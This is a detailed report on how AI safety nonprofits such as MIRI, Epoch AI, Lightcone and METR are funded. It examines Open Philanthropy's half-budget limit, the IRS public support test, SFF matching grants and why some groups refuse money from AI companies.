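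If f is the foundation's share and everyone else gives small amounts, public support is 1 − f + 0.02. It is at least one third if the foundation gives no more than about 68.7%, and above 10% if the foundation gives less than 92%. So a charity with a 50% funder and many small donors easily passes the one-third threshold, with 52%. But limiting the largest donor's share does not ensure that a charity passes. If the other half comes from five people who each give 10%, only 2% counts from each of them and from the foundation, and public support falls to 12%.

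The result of the public support test also depends on which account the money comes from. The IRS's *Publicly supported charities* counts money from government and other publicly supported organisations as public support. Well-Fed World's *Calculating Public Support & Large “Excess” Contributions* explains that the 2% rule does not apply to a gift from another public charity. If the $2.4 million in the example came from such a charity, public support would be 100% instead of 22%. Some of the money Open Philanthropy directed came through a donor-advised fund, and so from a public charity. A grantee could therefore pass the test comfortably and still depend on Open Philanthropy's advice for most of its income.

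A charity can also leave an unusual grant out of the calculation. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* gives the example of an animal shelter with annual revenues of $20 million that unexpectedly inherits $100 million from someone with no connection to it. A grant that the same foundation renews every few years would be much harder to describe as unexpected.

Bollard mentioned the public support test only as one consideration for one charity, Compassion in World Farming USA, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have given it as the reason for a general limit. If the test had been the reason, a limit of about two thirds would have made more sense than a half.

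## How far has the limit been applied to AI safety organisations?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it aimed to pay about half of the budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then worked mainly on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems under control. MIRI's published figures suggest that Open Philanthropy's funding stayed close to half of MIRI's expected spending until 2020, when it rose to about 60%. Open Philanthropy accounts for a far higher share of the listed donations to Epoch AI, another AI safety grantee.

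### MIRI from 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a grant of $500,000. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found its technical quality hard to judge. It had also made few other grants in the field, so it worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The grant was slightly smaller than the $589,248 that MIRI raised from 251 donors in that year's fundraiser, and about a quarter of the $2.1 million MIRI spent the next year. A 50% limit would have allowed roughly twice as much, so doubts about the research probably kept the grant small.

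A year later those doubts had eased a little. A respected machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research overall, but gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains how MIRI and Open Philanthropy arrived at $1.25 million a year. This was half of MIRI's conservative estimate of how much it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to paying more, but only if MIRI could use the money well and found enough other support to keep Open Philanthropy's share at no more than half. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy had written that a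 charity's total funding becomes "fragile" when it depends too much on one funder.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have matched other donors' gifts to MIRI dollar for dollar in 2018, though a donor who read those terms might have expected it to. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it raised just over $5.1 million that year, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Other donors therefore gave about $3.7 million, and a 50% limit on the money raised would have let Open Philanthropy give the same amount. Since it could already have given more under that limit, another dollar from other donors would not have removed a constraint on its giving.

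Outside donations may still have led to larger grants later. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, 42% of it in cryptocurrency. It used the unexpected money to recruit faster, raise some salaries and move to a larger office. It had planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 but spent $3.75 million. After growing, MIRI could use a larger grant, as Ryan had suggested in a comment on Shulman's objection to annual splitting.

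In early 2019 Open Philanthropy's new committee for effective altruism groups awarded MIRI another $2,112,500 over two years. MIRI (2019) calculated that this brought Open Philanthropy's support for that year to about $2.31 million, including the last payment of the 2017 grant. In November Open Philanthropy added $540,000, raising the award to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* does not mention a target share.

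Open Philanthropy's $2.31 million was still close to half (48%) of the $4.8 million that MIRI (2018) had expected to spend in 2019. MIRI's spending then grew to around $6 million. Open Philanthropy's share of that was 38%, or 47% if it paid all of the November addition that year.

In 2020 the same committee recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI, the largest it had received up to then. MIRI (2020) said that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or "roughly 60%" of its predicted budgets.

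| Period | Open Philanthropy's support | Share of the budget MIRI expected | Share of what MIRI spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 million | 50% of $2.8 million | 37% of $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $2.3–2.8 million | 48% of $4.8 million, before the November addition | 38–47% of about $6 million |
| 2020–21, yearly average | $4.38 million | about 60% | 57% of the $7.7 million spent in 2020 |

The table leaves out 2017 because the first $1.25 million arrived that October and was meant for later years. It was 60% of what MIRI spent in 2017 but 22% of what it raised. To judge whether a funder kept to a limit, one has to choose between measuring its share of spending and its share of money raised, and the two can differ widely for a charity that is growing or saving.

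Good Ventures' share of MIRI's budget in 2020 was below 60%. Open Philanthropy had planned for $1.46 million of the new grant to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only the remaining $6,243,750. If Good Ventures also paid the $1.06 million left from the 2019 grant, it gave $3.65 million a year. MIRI's 60% figure implies that MIRI expected to spend about $7.3 million a year, so Good Ventures would have paid almost exactly half.

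This may be a coincidence, since neither organisation said the committee was aiming for half. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership with Delo, and other funders provided his share. MIRI still got about 60% of its expected budget on the advice of one organisation.

By 2023 MIRI had begun to turn from technical research to public campaigning and policy, and it now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million, more than its median forecast of $8 million for that year's spending, though MIRI will spend the money over several years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks Moskovitz himself and does not mention Coefficient Giving. His gift made up 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the fundraiser and two large donations that followed it. The gift shows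 that a limit on an institution's grants need not apply to personal donations from the people who fund that institution.

### Grantees above and below half

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, relies on Coefficient Giving much more than MIRI did. Its *Support us* page lists every donor who has given at least $70,000. Coefficient Giving awarded $8.57 million of the roughly $9.96 million listed for 2025, or 86%. From January to early October 2026, it awarded $26.1 million, and the only other donor listed for that period, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, awarded $646,000. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have provided about 96% of the donations with a stated amount.

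These are awards, and the largest may pay for several years of work. The list also leaves out small gifts and Epoch AI's income from contracts with companies and governments, so Coefficient Giving's share of the whole budget must be lower than 96%. But Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations, so even if contracts brought in nearly half, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 48% of the total. If contracts brought in less, its share would be well above half.

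MIRI could meet its condition in 2017 because it had spent years building up individual supporters, and 637 people or organisations gave to it in 2018. A strict 50% limit on the money raised would have been much harder on Epoch AI. In 2025 its other listed donors gave about $1.4 million. Not counting contract income or small gifts, Coefficient Giving could have given only about $1.4 million as well, leaving Epoch AI with about $2.8 million instead of almost $10 million.

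Open Philanthropy also accepted a share of two thirds when it offered the Long-Term Future Fund a two-for-one match in 2023. A funder's share can be much smaller when it supports a university group. Open Philanthropy paid for work by Percy Liang at Stanford on Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking skills. A funder could pay for all of a professor's work on such a project and still provide a tiny fraction of the university's budget. The professor would depend on the funder as much as an independent charity would, but a limit based on the organisation's budget would never apply.

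### One funder's share of the field

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people looking for grants, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025. The other funders it lists gave about $154 million, so Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the total. Its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and about $780 million from the others, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 56%.

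Both percentages are approximate. The $400 million counts only published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders on the list sometimes give through one another. The digest gives $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts its grants to all causes at $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. Using the $29 million figure raises Coefficient Giving's share by only about one percentage point.

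The forecast for 2026 is much less certain. For it to hold, Coefficient Giving would have to give about $1 billion to AI safety alone, as much as it reportedly gave to all its causes together in 2025. The digest estimated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The forecast also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. If these and the other funders gave as much as expected but Coefficient Giving stayed at $400 million, its share would fall to 34%.

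Coefficient Giving has not published a percentage of its own. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money, and estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, a range that includes the digest's total for the following year.

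### Where a fair share exceeds half

Under the fair-share method that Karnofsky described in 2021, a funder with most of the money available to a charity pays most of the charity's budget. A 50% limit would stop the funder well before it reached that share.

Take an AI safety group with a $5 million budget, and suppose that every funder in the digest would consider supporting it:

| Coefficient Giving's share of the available money | Its fair share of the budget | The most it can pay under a 50% limit on the planned budget |
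|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in 2025 | $3.6 million | $2.5 million |
| 56%, if the 2026 forecast is right | $2.8 million | $2.5 million |
| 34%, if only the other funders grow | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |

With the 2025 figures, a funder using the fair-share method would give the group $1.1 million more than the limit allows. If Coefficient Giving's share of the field fell to about half, the funder would give nearly the same amount under either rule. If the share fell further, a fair-share funder would give less than the limit allows.

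The difference is even larger for the field as a whole. Suppose Coefficient Giving had supplied no more than half of the money each group raised in 2025, and the other listed funders had supplied the rest. Coefficient Giving could then have given only $154 million to match their $154 million, leaving $246 million of its $400 million unspent. In reality, small donors, contracts and university budgets would have let it give more. But a funder with nearly three quarters of the money can't keep to half everywhere unless it holds back much of its funding or its grantees find other income.

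Few groups can approach every funder, though. If only Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would consider funding a group, Coefficient Giving's fair share would be 92%, based on the 2025 figures.

### What Coefficient Giving says now

Coefficient Giving did not announce a limit of its own for AI safety grants in its 2025 article, written shortly before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy. It said many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. In those cases, it said, $1 from another funder can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. It had also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors.

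So the belief that Karnofsky called distorted in 2021 is now partly true, at least for some grantees. The grantee sets the limit, and may care about its reputation as much as its financial security. An outside dollar still doesn't lead Good Ventures to give more if it is already giving less than the group would accept, as Open Philanthropy was with MIRI in 2018.

A small donor usually can't tell which groups have such a target. Coefficient Giving invited people to ask about matching opportunities if they were giving more than $250,000 a year to AI safety.

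It also claimed that it could typically point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Matching alone can't explain this, because the matching money comes out of Good Ventures' other grants. If a dollar at the recommended group does k times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, a donor's dollar matched one for one does 2k − 1 times as much good. That is between 2 and 5 when k is between 1.5 and 3.

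Coefficient Giving had other reasons for the claim. Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, so other donors can choose from those. But the article gives no calculation for the range, and Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors.

Technical safety research is an example of why independent funders are useful. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to increase its support for this research as AI systems improved, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, was already making grants in the area. A limit on one funder's share of a charity's budget would not have corrected the mistake, because the groups it had overlooked were getting little or no money from Coefficient Giving.

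### When most of the money should come from elsewhere

Even half of the budget may be too large a share for one funder to provide to some policy groups. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote that some organisations can achieve more if most or all of their money comes from donors other than Good Ventures. He thought local funders were more appropriate for some types of policy organisation outside the United States. Other groups might prefer donors with no past or present ties to particular grantees or AI companies.

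Coefficient Giving made the same argument a year later, adding that European policy groups benefit from identifiably European funders and right-of-centre groups from identifiably right-of-centre ones. The source of money matters more in policy work than in, say, distributing bed nets, because it affects whether people will listen to a group.

For a European policy group with a budget of $2 million, Good Ventures' 72% fair share would be $1.44 million, and a 50% limit would allow $1 million. If lawmakers distrust American money, the best amount might be zero. Neither rule accounts for whether Good Ventures' money would make the group less effective.

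Someone still has to fund such a group. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and Muehlhauser said it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to work on global catastrophic risks in the past year. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving also tells applicants that their money might come from Good Ventures or from one of these other donors. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), for example, reports that both Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy had evaluated the research group and were recommending it to donors in their networks.

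But a recommendation is worth less to a charity than a grant. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other funders declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, though he said that together they often got the groups funded.

One critic replied that Good Ventures, which he estimated gave roughly $600 million a year, probably still accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. If the critic's $600 million was right, the $100 million or more that Coefficient Giving directed from other donors in 2024 would put Good Ventures' share at about 86% or less. But the critic's 95% estimate excluded money that other donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice, and nobody has published an estimate of that amount. The critic also accepted that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in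 AI governance.

Muehlhauser and the critic disagreed most about right-of-centre groups. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although Muehlhauser described the boundaries as fuzzy. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, but that there were too few promising proposals. The critic thought that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. If so, Open Philanthropy would have seen few proposals even when there were people capable of doing the work.

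## How do AI safety organisations raise the rest of their budgets?

AI safety organisations raise the rest of their budgets from a second very rich donor, several foundations, a few governments and a few hundred individuals. In recent appeals, some groups say they have lost a large funder. Others say they want to be independent of the AI companies they study, have matching funds to offer, or want more savings.

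Four groups that appealed to donors in 2025 had very different amounts left:

| Group | Sum sought | How long its money would last | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6 million, including a $1.6 million match | about 15 months | savings for two years, and new staff |
| Forethought | $3.9 million | until mid-December 2026, without expanding | new research and new staff |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million, to be doubled by a match | seven months | staying open through 2026, and new staff |
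| Lightcone Infrastructure | $3 million | less than a month | earlier funders had stopped or cut their grants |

None of these appeals seems to have been prompted by a 50% limit at Coefficient Giving. Donors who still believe in the strict rule that Karnofsky denied in 2021 probably did not get the idea from them.

MIRI had the most comfortable finances of the four. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and about $8 million in 2026. It had $10 million in reserve but wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so that it could hire people and begin long projects with more confidence. It had moved from research to campaigning since its last fundraiser, in 2019, and did not know how many of its old supporters would pay for the new work. Partly for that reason, it could not say whether it would hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more.

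MIRI received $1.8 million from about 350 donors and the full $1.6 million match. Of these donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money, so MIRI had kept some of its old supporters through six years without a fundraiser. It was still $2.6 million short of its goal and expected to spend much of 2026 asking for more. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the goal and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, together about seven times what the 350 donors had given.

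Palisade Research studies how AI systems could hack computers and deceive or persuade people. According to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research*, Open Philanthropy gave it $2.12 million for general support in 2025. Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) offered donors a one-for-one match on up to $1.13 million. If Palisade raised that $1.13 million, received the same amount in matching funds and had no other income, Open Philanthropy's share would be 48% (2.12 ÷ 4.38). This doesn't show that a 50% limit was applied, because the size of the match could have produced the figure by chance, and Open Philanthropy's money may have been for more than one year.

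### Lightcone after Open Philanthropy

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a website that hosts much of the public discussion of AI safety, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes grants worth $2.96 million over two years. That is nearly $1.5 million a year, about three quarters of what Lightcone now needs annually from all its donors. Most of the money was for LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024, LessWrong lost its main funder too.

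Lightcone Infrastructure spent about $3.1 million of donations in 2025. It spent $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 on covering Lighthaven's losses, and $1 million on mortgage interest deferred from 2024. Without that interest payment, it needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026.

Lightcone Infrastructure expected to close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it raised only that much, it would have to mortgage a property it owned next door. The mortgage would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from Lighthaven, so a shortage in one year would have made the next year's budget harder to raise.

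Lightcone told donors that many of its past funders still considered its work cost-effective but had stopped or reduced their support because of "political or institutional constraints". Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly supported this claim. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, had been strongly positive for the field and probably still would be in the medium term, but he was speaking only of those two websites. Open Philanthropy had given its exit grant for Lightcone's other work in 2023, so Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 cannot explain the loss of that funding.

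It is easier for a small donor to work out what a gift adds when a large funder has left than when that funder limits its share of the budget. Good Ventures was giving Lightcone nothing, so a gift to Lightcone could neither replace Good Ventures' money nor bring in more of it. Each dollar given added a dollar to Lightcone's budget, plus 12.5 cents from a match on the first $2.6 million.

The donors who might replace Open Philanthropy did not all agree with it, or with each other. Lightcone collected their opinions in its appeal, including some unfriendly ones:

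- One wanted to support Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong was better for the world than the blogs it drew writers away from.
- Another worked out that six employees were costing about $230,000 each and suggested halving their pay.
- A third gave $3,000 out of gratitude, but thought that money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.
- Mikhail Samin advised people not to give at all, because he objected to how Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, ran it.

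Karnofsky had wanted charities to answer to someone other than Open Philanthropy, and Lightcone now did. It is hard to tell whether this improved its decisions. Some critics wanted more of what others wanted less of, so Lightcone could not satisfy them all.

Lightcone Infrastructure seems to have raised enough to survive. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) recorded $1,457,155 in gifts, only about $57,000 more than the minimum it had expected to need to stay open. The match would add about $182,000, and Lightcone also took donations in other ways.

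### One donor behind the matches

MIRI, Palisade and Lightcone got their matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each adviser, and software combined his preferences with their estimates to produce suggested grants, which he could adjust.

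The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million SFF had expected. About $9.7 million of this, or 28%, was available only if the recipients raised money from other people. These are the sums for some of the better-known groups:

| Group | SFF's total recommendation | Amount listed as a match |
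|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | none |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 |

MIRI and Palisade both advertised their whole recommendation as a match. The amounts they advertised differ from those on SFF's list by the amount of the fast early grants SFF had already awarded them, and SFF made some of those grants conditional on matching too. Lightcone, by contrast, advertised at most $325,000.

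Only a small group of people makes these decisions. MIRI's chief executive and president were both among the twelve advisers, although nearly all of MIRI's money came from a panel that neither of them sat on.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began matching in 2025. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists aims that include bringing more donors into the field and making grantees more independent. Each applicant proposes its own terms. In SFF's example, a charity asks for $35,000 outright, plus two dollars for each dollar it raises from others, on up to $50,000 of donations. If SFF decides to give it $100,000, the charity gets $35,000 immediately and must raise $32,500 from others to claim the remaining $65,000.

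Applicants who accept a match have a better chance of getting money, because SFF's software counts the outside donations as part of what the match achieves. Suppose every dollar does the same amount of good and the charity claims the whole match. A $100,000 match at one for one requires $100,000 in donations, so it counts for about $200,000. At 25 cents on the dollar, it requires $400,000 and counts for about $500,000. A charity therefore improves its chances by offering its donors a less generous match, which may be one reason Lightcone's donors got only 12.5 cents on the dollar.

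This way of counting credits a match with donations that people might have made anyway. SFF counts gifts that donors promised before it announced the match, provided the money arrives afterwards, and donors do not have to know that the match exists. It also counts money from foundations. A charity that wants new supporters can ask SFF to exclude a regular large donor, but it does not have to. Without that exclusion, the charity could use a grant from Coefficient Giving to claim the entire match without gaining any donors.

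MIRI's match depended on individual donors, who had given $515,000 of the required $1.6 million by Christmas Eve. They gave nearly $1.3 million more in the final week, including $582,000 on the last day. The final total was about $202,000 more than the match required, so it would have been met without any one gift smaller than that. Donors could not have known this in December, and some may have given only because the deadline was close.

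AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers do research, was more candid than most about its match, explaining that SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it on something else. A donor who thinks well of SFF's other grants should therefore not count the matching dollar as a full extra dollar of good.

Open Philanthropy had a similar aim in 2023, when it replaced a fixed grant to the Long-Term Future Fund with a two-for-one match. By 21 December, donors had used up the full $3.5 million in matching money, while the EA Infrastructure Fund, on the same terms, had claimed only $1.3 million.

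The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, and it is continuing its matches that year.

A group that got half its money from Good Ventures and half from SFF would satisfy a 50% limit but still depend on one couple and one other donor.

### Advisers, governments and individuals

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs funds that anyone can join, directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that its AI team supports neglected areas such as US policy advocacy, where some groups prefer not to take Good Ventures' money.

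Governments mostly pay for particular pieces of work. Epoch AI, for example, has advised the European Union's AI Office and a British government department. METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, has a contract with the same EU office and is also supported by Britain's AI Security Institute. Contracts like these add to a group's income but require extra work.

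Foundation grants can be just as specific. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for collaboration with outside researchers. Such a grant raises the funder's share of a group's income even if it pays for little of the rent, fundraising or salaries of other staff.

The Navigation Fund stepped in to fund Wild Animal Initiative, but Lightcone had to rely on individuals. Some groups raise money from individuals through Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public. According to Manifund, Apart Research, which trains people to do AI safety research, raised $135,000 there in an urgent appeal in 2025. Richard Ngo, one of the site's "regrantors", who decide how to give away other people's money, supplied $100,000 of it, or 74%. A public appeal can therefore leave a group as dependent on one person as a foundation grant can leave it on one foundation.

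Lightcone thought employees of the AI company Anthropic might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, as they became able to sell their shares.

### Why some groups refuse money from AI companies

METR could not accept any of that money because its staff assess AI companies' claims that their systems are safe, and income from those companies could bias the assessments. METR has never taken payment from AI companies, and it now also refuses donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced systems.

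METR used to be less strict. Elizabeth Barnes said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. This 50% limit applied to a whole class of donors who shared an interest. A separate limit on each donor would not have stopped employees of one company from together supplying the whole budget, because a hundred of them could each give 1%.

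METR still uses free access to the companies' AI systems, and Barnes acknowledged that it was not immune to conflicting incentives. If a company withdrew that access, a donation could not easily replace it.

The ban also excludes some of the people most able to give and most familiar with the work. METR has to hire researchers whom AI companies would pay very well, and Barnes said fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree. Its supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which is run from TED and raises money for ambitious charities. Coefficient Giving is not on METR's list of supporters, though the list is incomplete.

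One reader saw METR's success with the Audacious Project as a reason for effective altruists to give elsewhere. If METR could attract donors who would otherwise spend their money less well, its usual supporters could concentrate on groups that couldn't. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because if everyone followed it, METR would lose part of the wide donor base that METR's *Why donate?* says protects its independence.

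Epoch AI, by contrast, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including building a difficult mathematics test for OpenAI. It insists on editorial control over anything it publishes, and aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors do not subsidise the companies. It spends any profit on its own research, mainly work it makes freely available to the public.

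These contracts make Epoch AI less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of its donations. If Epoch AI refused such contracts, as METR does, Coefficient Giving's share of its income would rise. A group sometimes has to give up some independence from the AI industry to become less dependent on its largest donor, or the reverse.

FAR.AI, which does technical safety research and runs workshops, takes money from both philanthropies and a fund with industry support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund among its main supporters in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argued that having several funders would help it keep its research independent, offer people long-term jobs and survive changes in funders' priorities.

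A list of funders does not show how much a group depends on each one. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, about 3% of the $30 million. FAR.AI did not publish the other shares, so the announcement does not show whether Coefficient Giving promised a quarter of the money or four fifths of it.

### Who pays for the search

Raising the rest of the budget takes staff time. Lightcone wrote an appeal of almost 15,000 words and promised a T-shirt to anyone who gave more than $1,000, a plaque for more than $2,000 and a named room or other structure for more than $20,000. This work makes AI safer only when explaining a group's plans to strangers improves the plans.

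Larger groups can spread the effort of fundraising over a bigger budget. To claim anything from SFF for a given quarter, a group must earn at least $10,000 in matching money. That means raising $10,000 in those three months with a one-for-one match, or $40,000 with a match of 25 cents on the dollar. MIRI took in more than $40,000 on an average day in the last week of December. AI Safety Camp's donation page showed $20,000 raised towards a match of $110,000, though it also collected money elsewhere.

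A new group may have no past donors to write to. MIRI could call on people who had supported it years earlier, and Lightcone on readers who had used LessWrong for a decade. A group founded last year has to persuade people who have never heard of it, and it will often need a large first grant before anyone else takes it seriously. A strict 50% limit would hurt new groups most, yet a large funder also has the best reason to pay for nearly all of their budgets for a few years.

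Older groups are in a similar position if few donors like their research. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies unusual questions such as how AI systems might avoid destructive conflicts with one another, wanted $400,000 to expand and to keep its reserves at 12 months of spending. Few people outside the field would understand such an appeal, let alone donate. If a large funder pays only half of every group's budget, popular groups will raise the rest more easily, whether or not their work is better.

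There seems to be no documented case of Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving cutting or delaying a grant to an AI safety organisation because of a budget-share limit. The closest case is MIRI's 2017 grant, which Open Philanthropy set at half of a planned budget, but MIRI raised far more than the other half. Lightcone's well-documented losses came from funders leaving rather than from such a limit.

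Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common. A grantee rarely learns how much a funder would have given without the limit, and one that does has reason to keep quiet if it hopes for another grant. There are also no published fundraising appeals from groups that never opened because they could not find a second donor.
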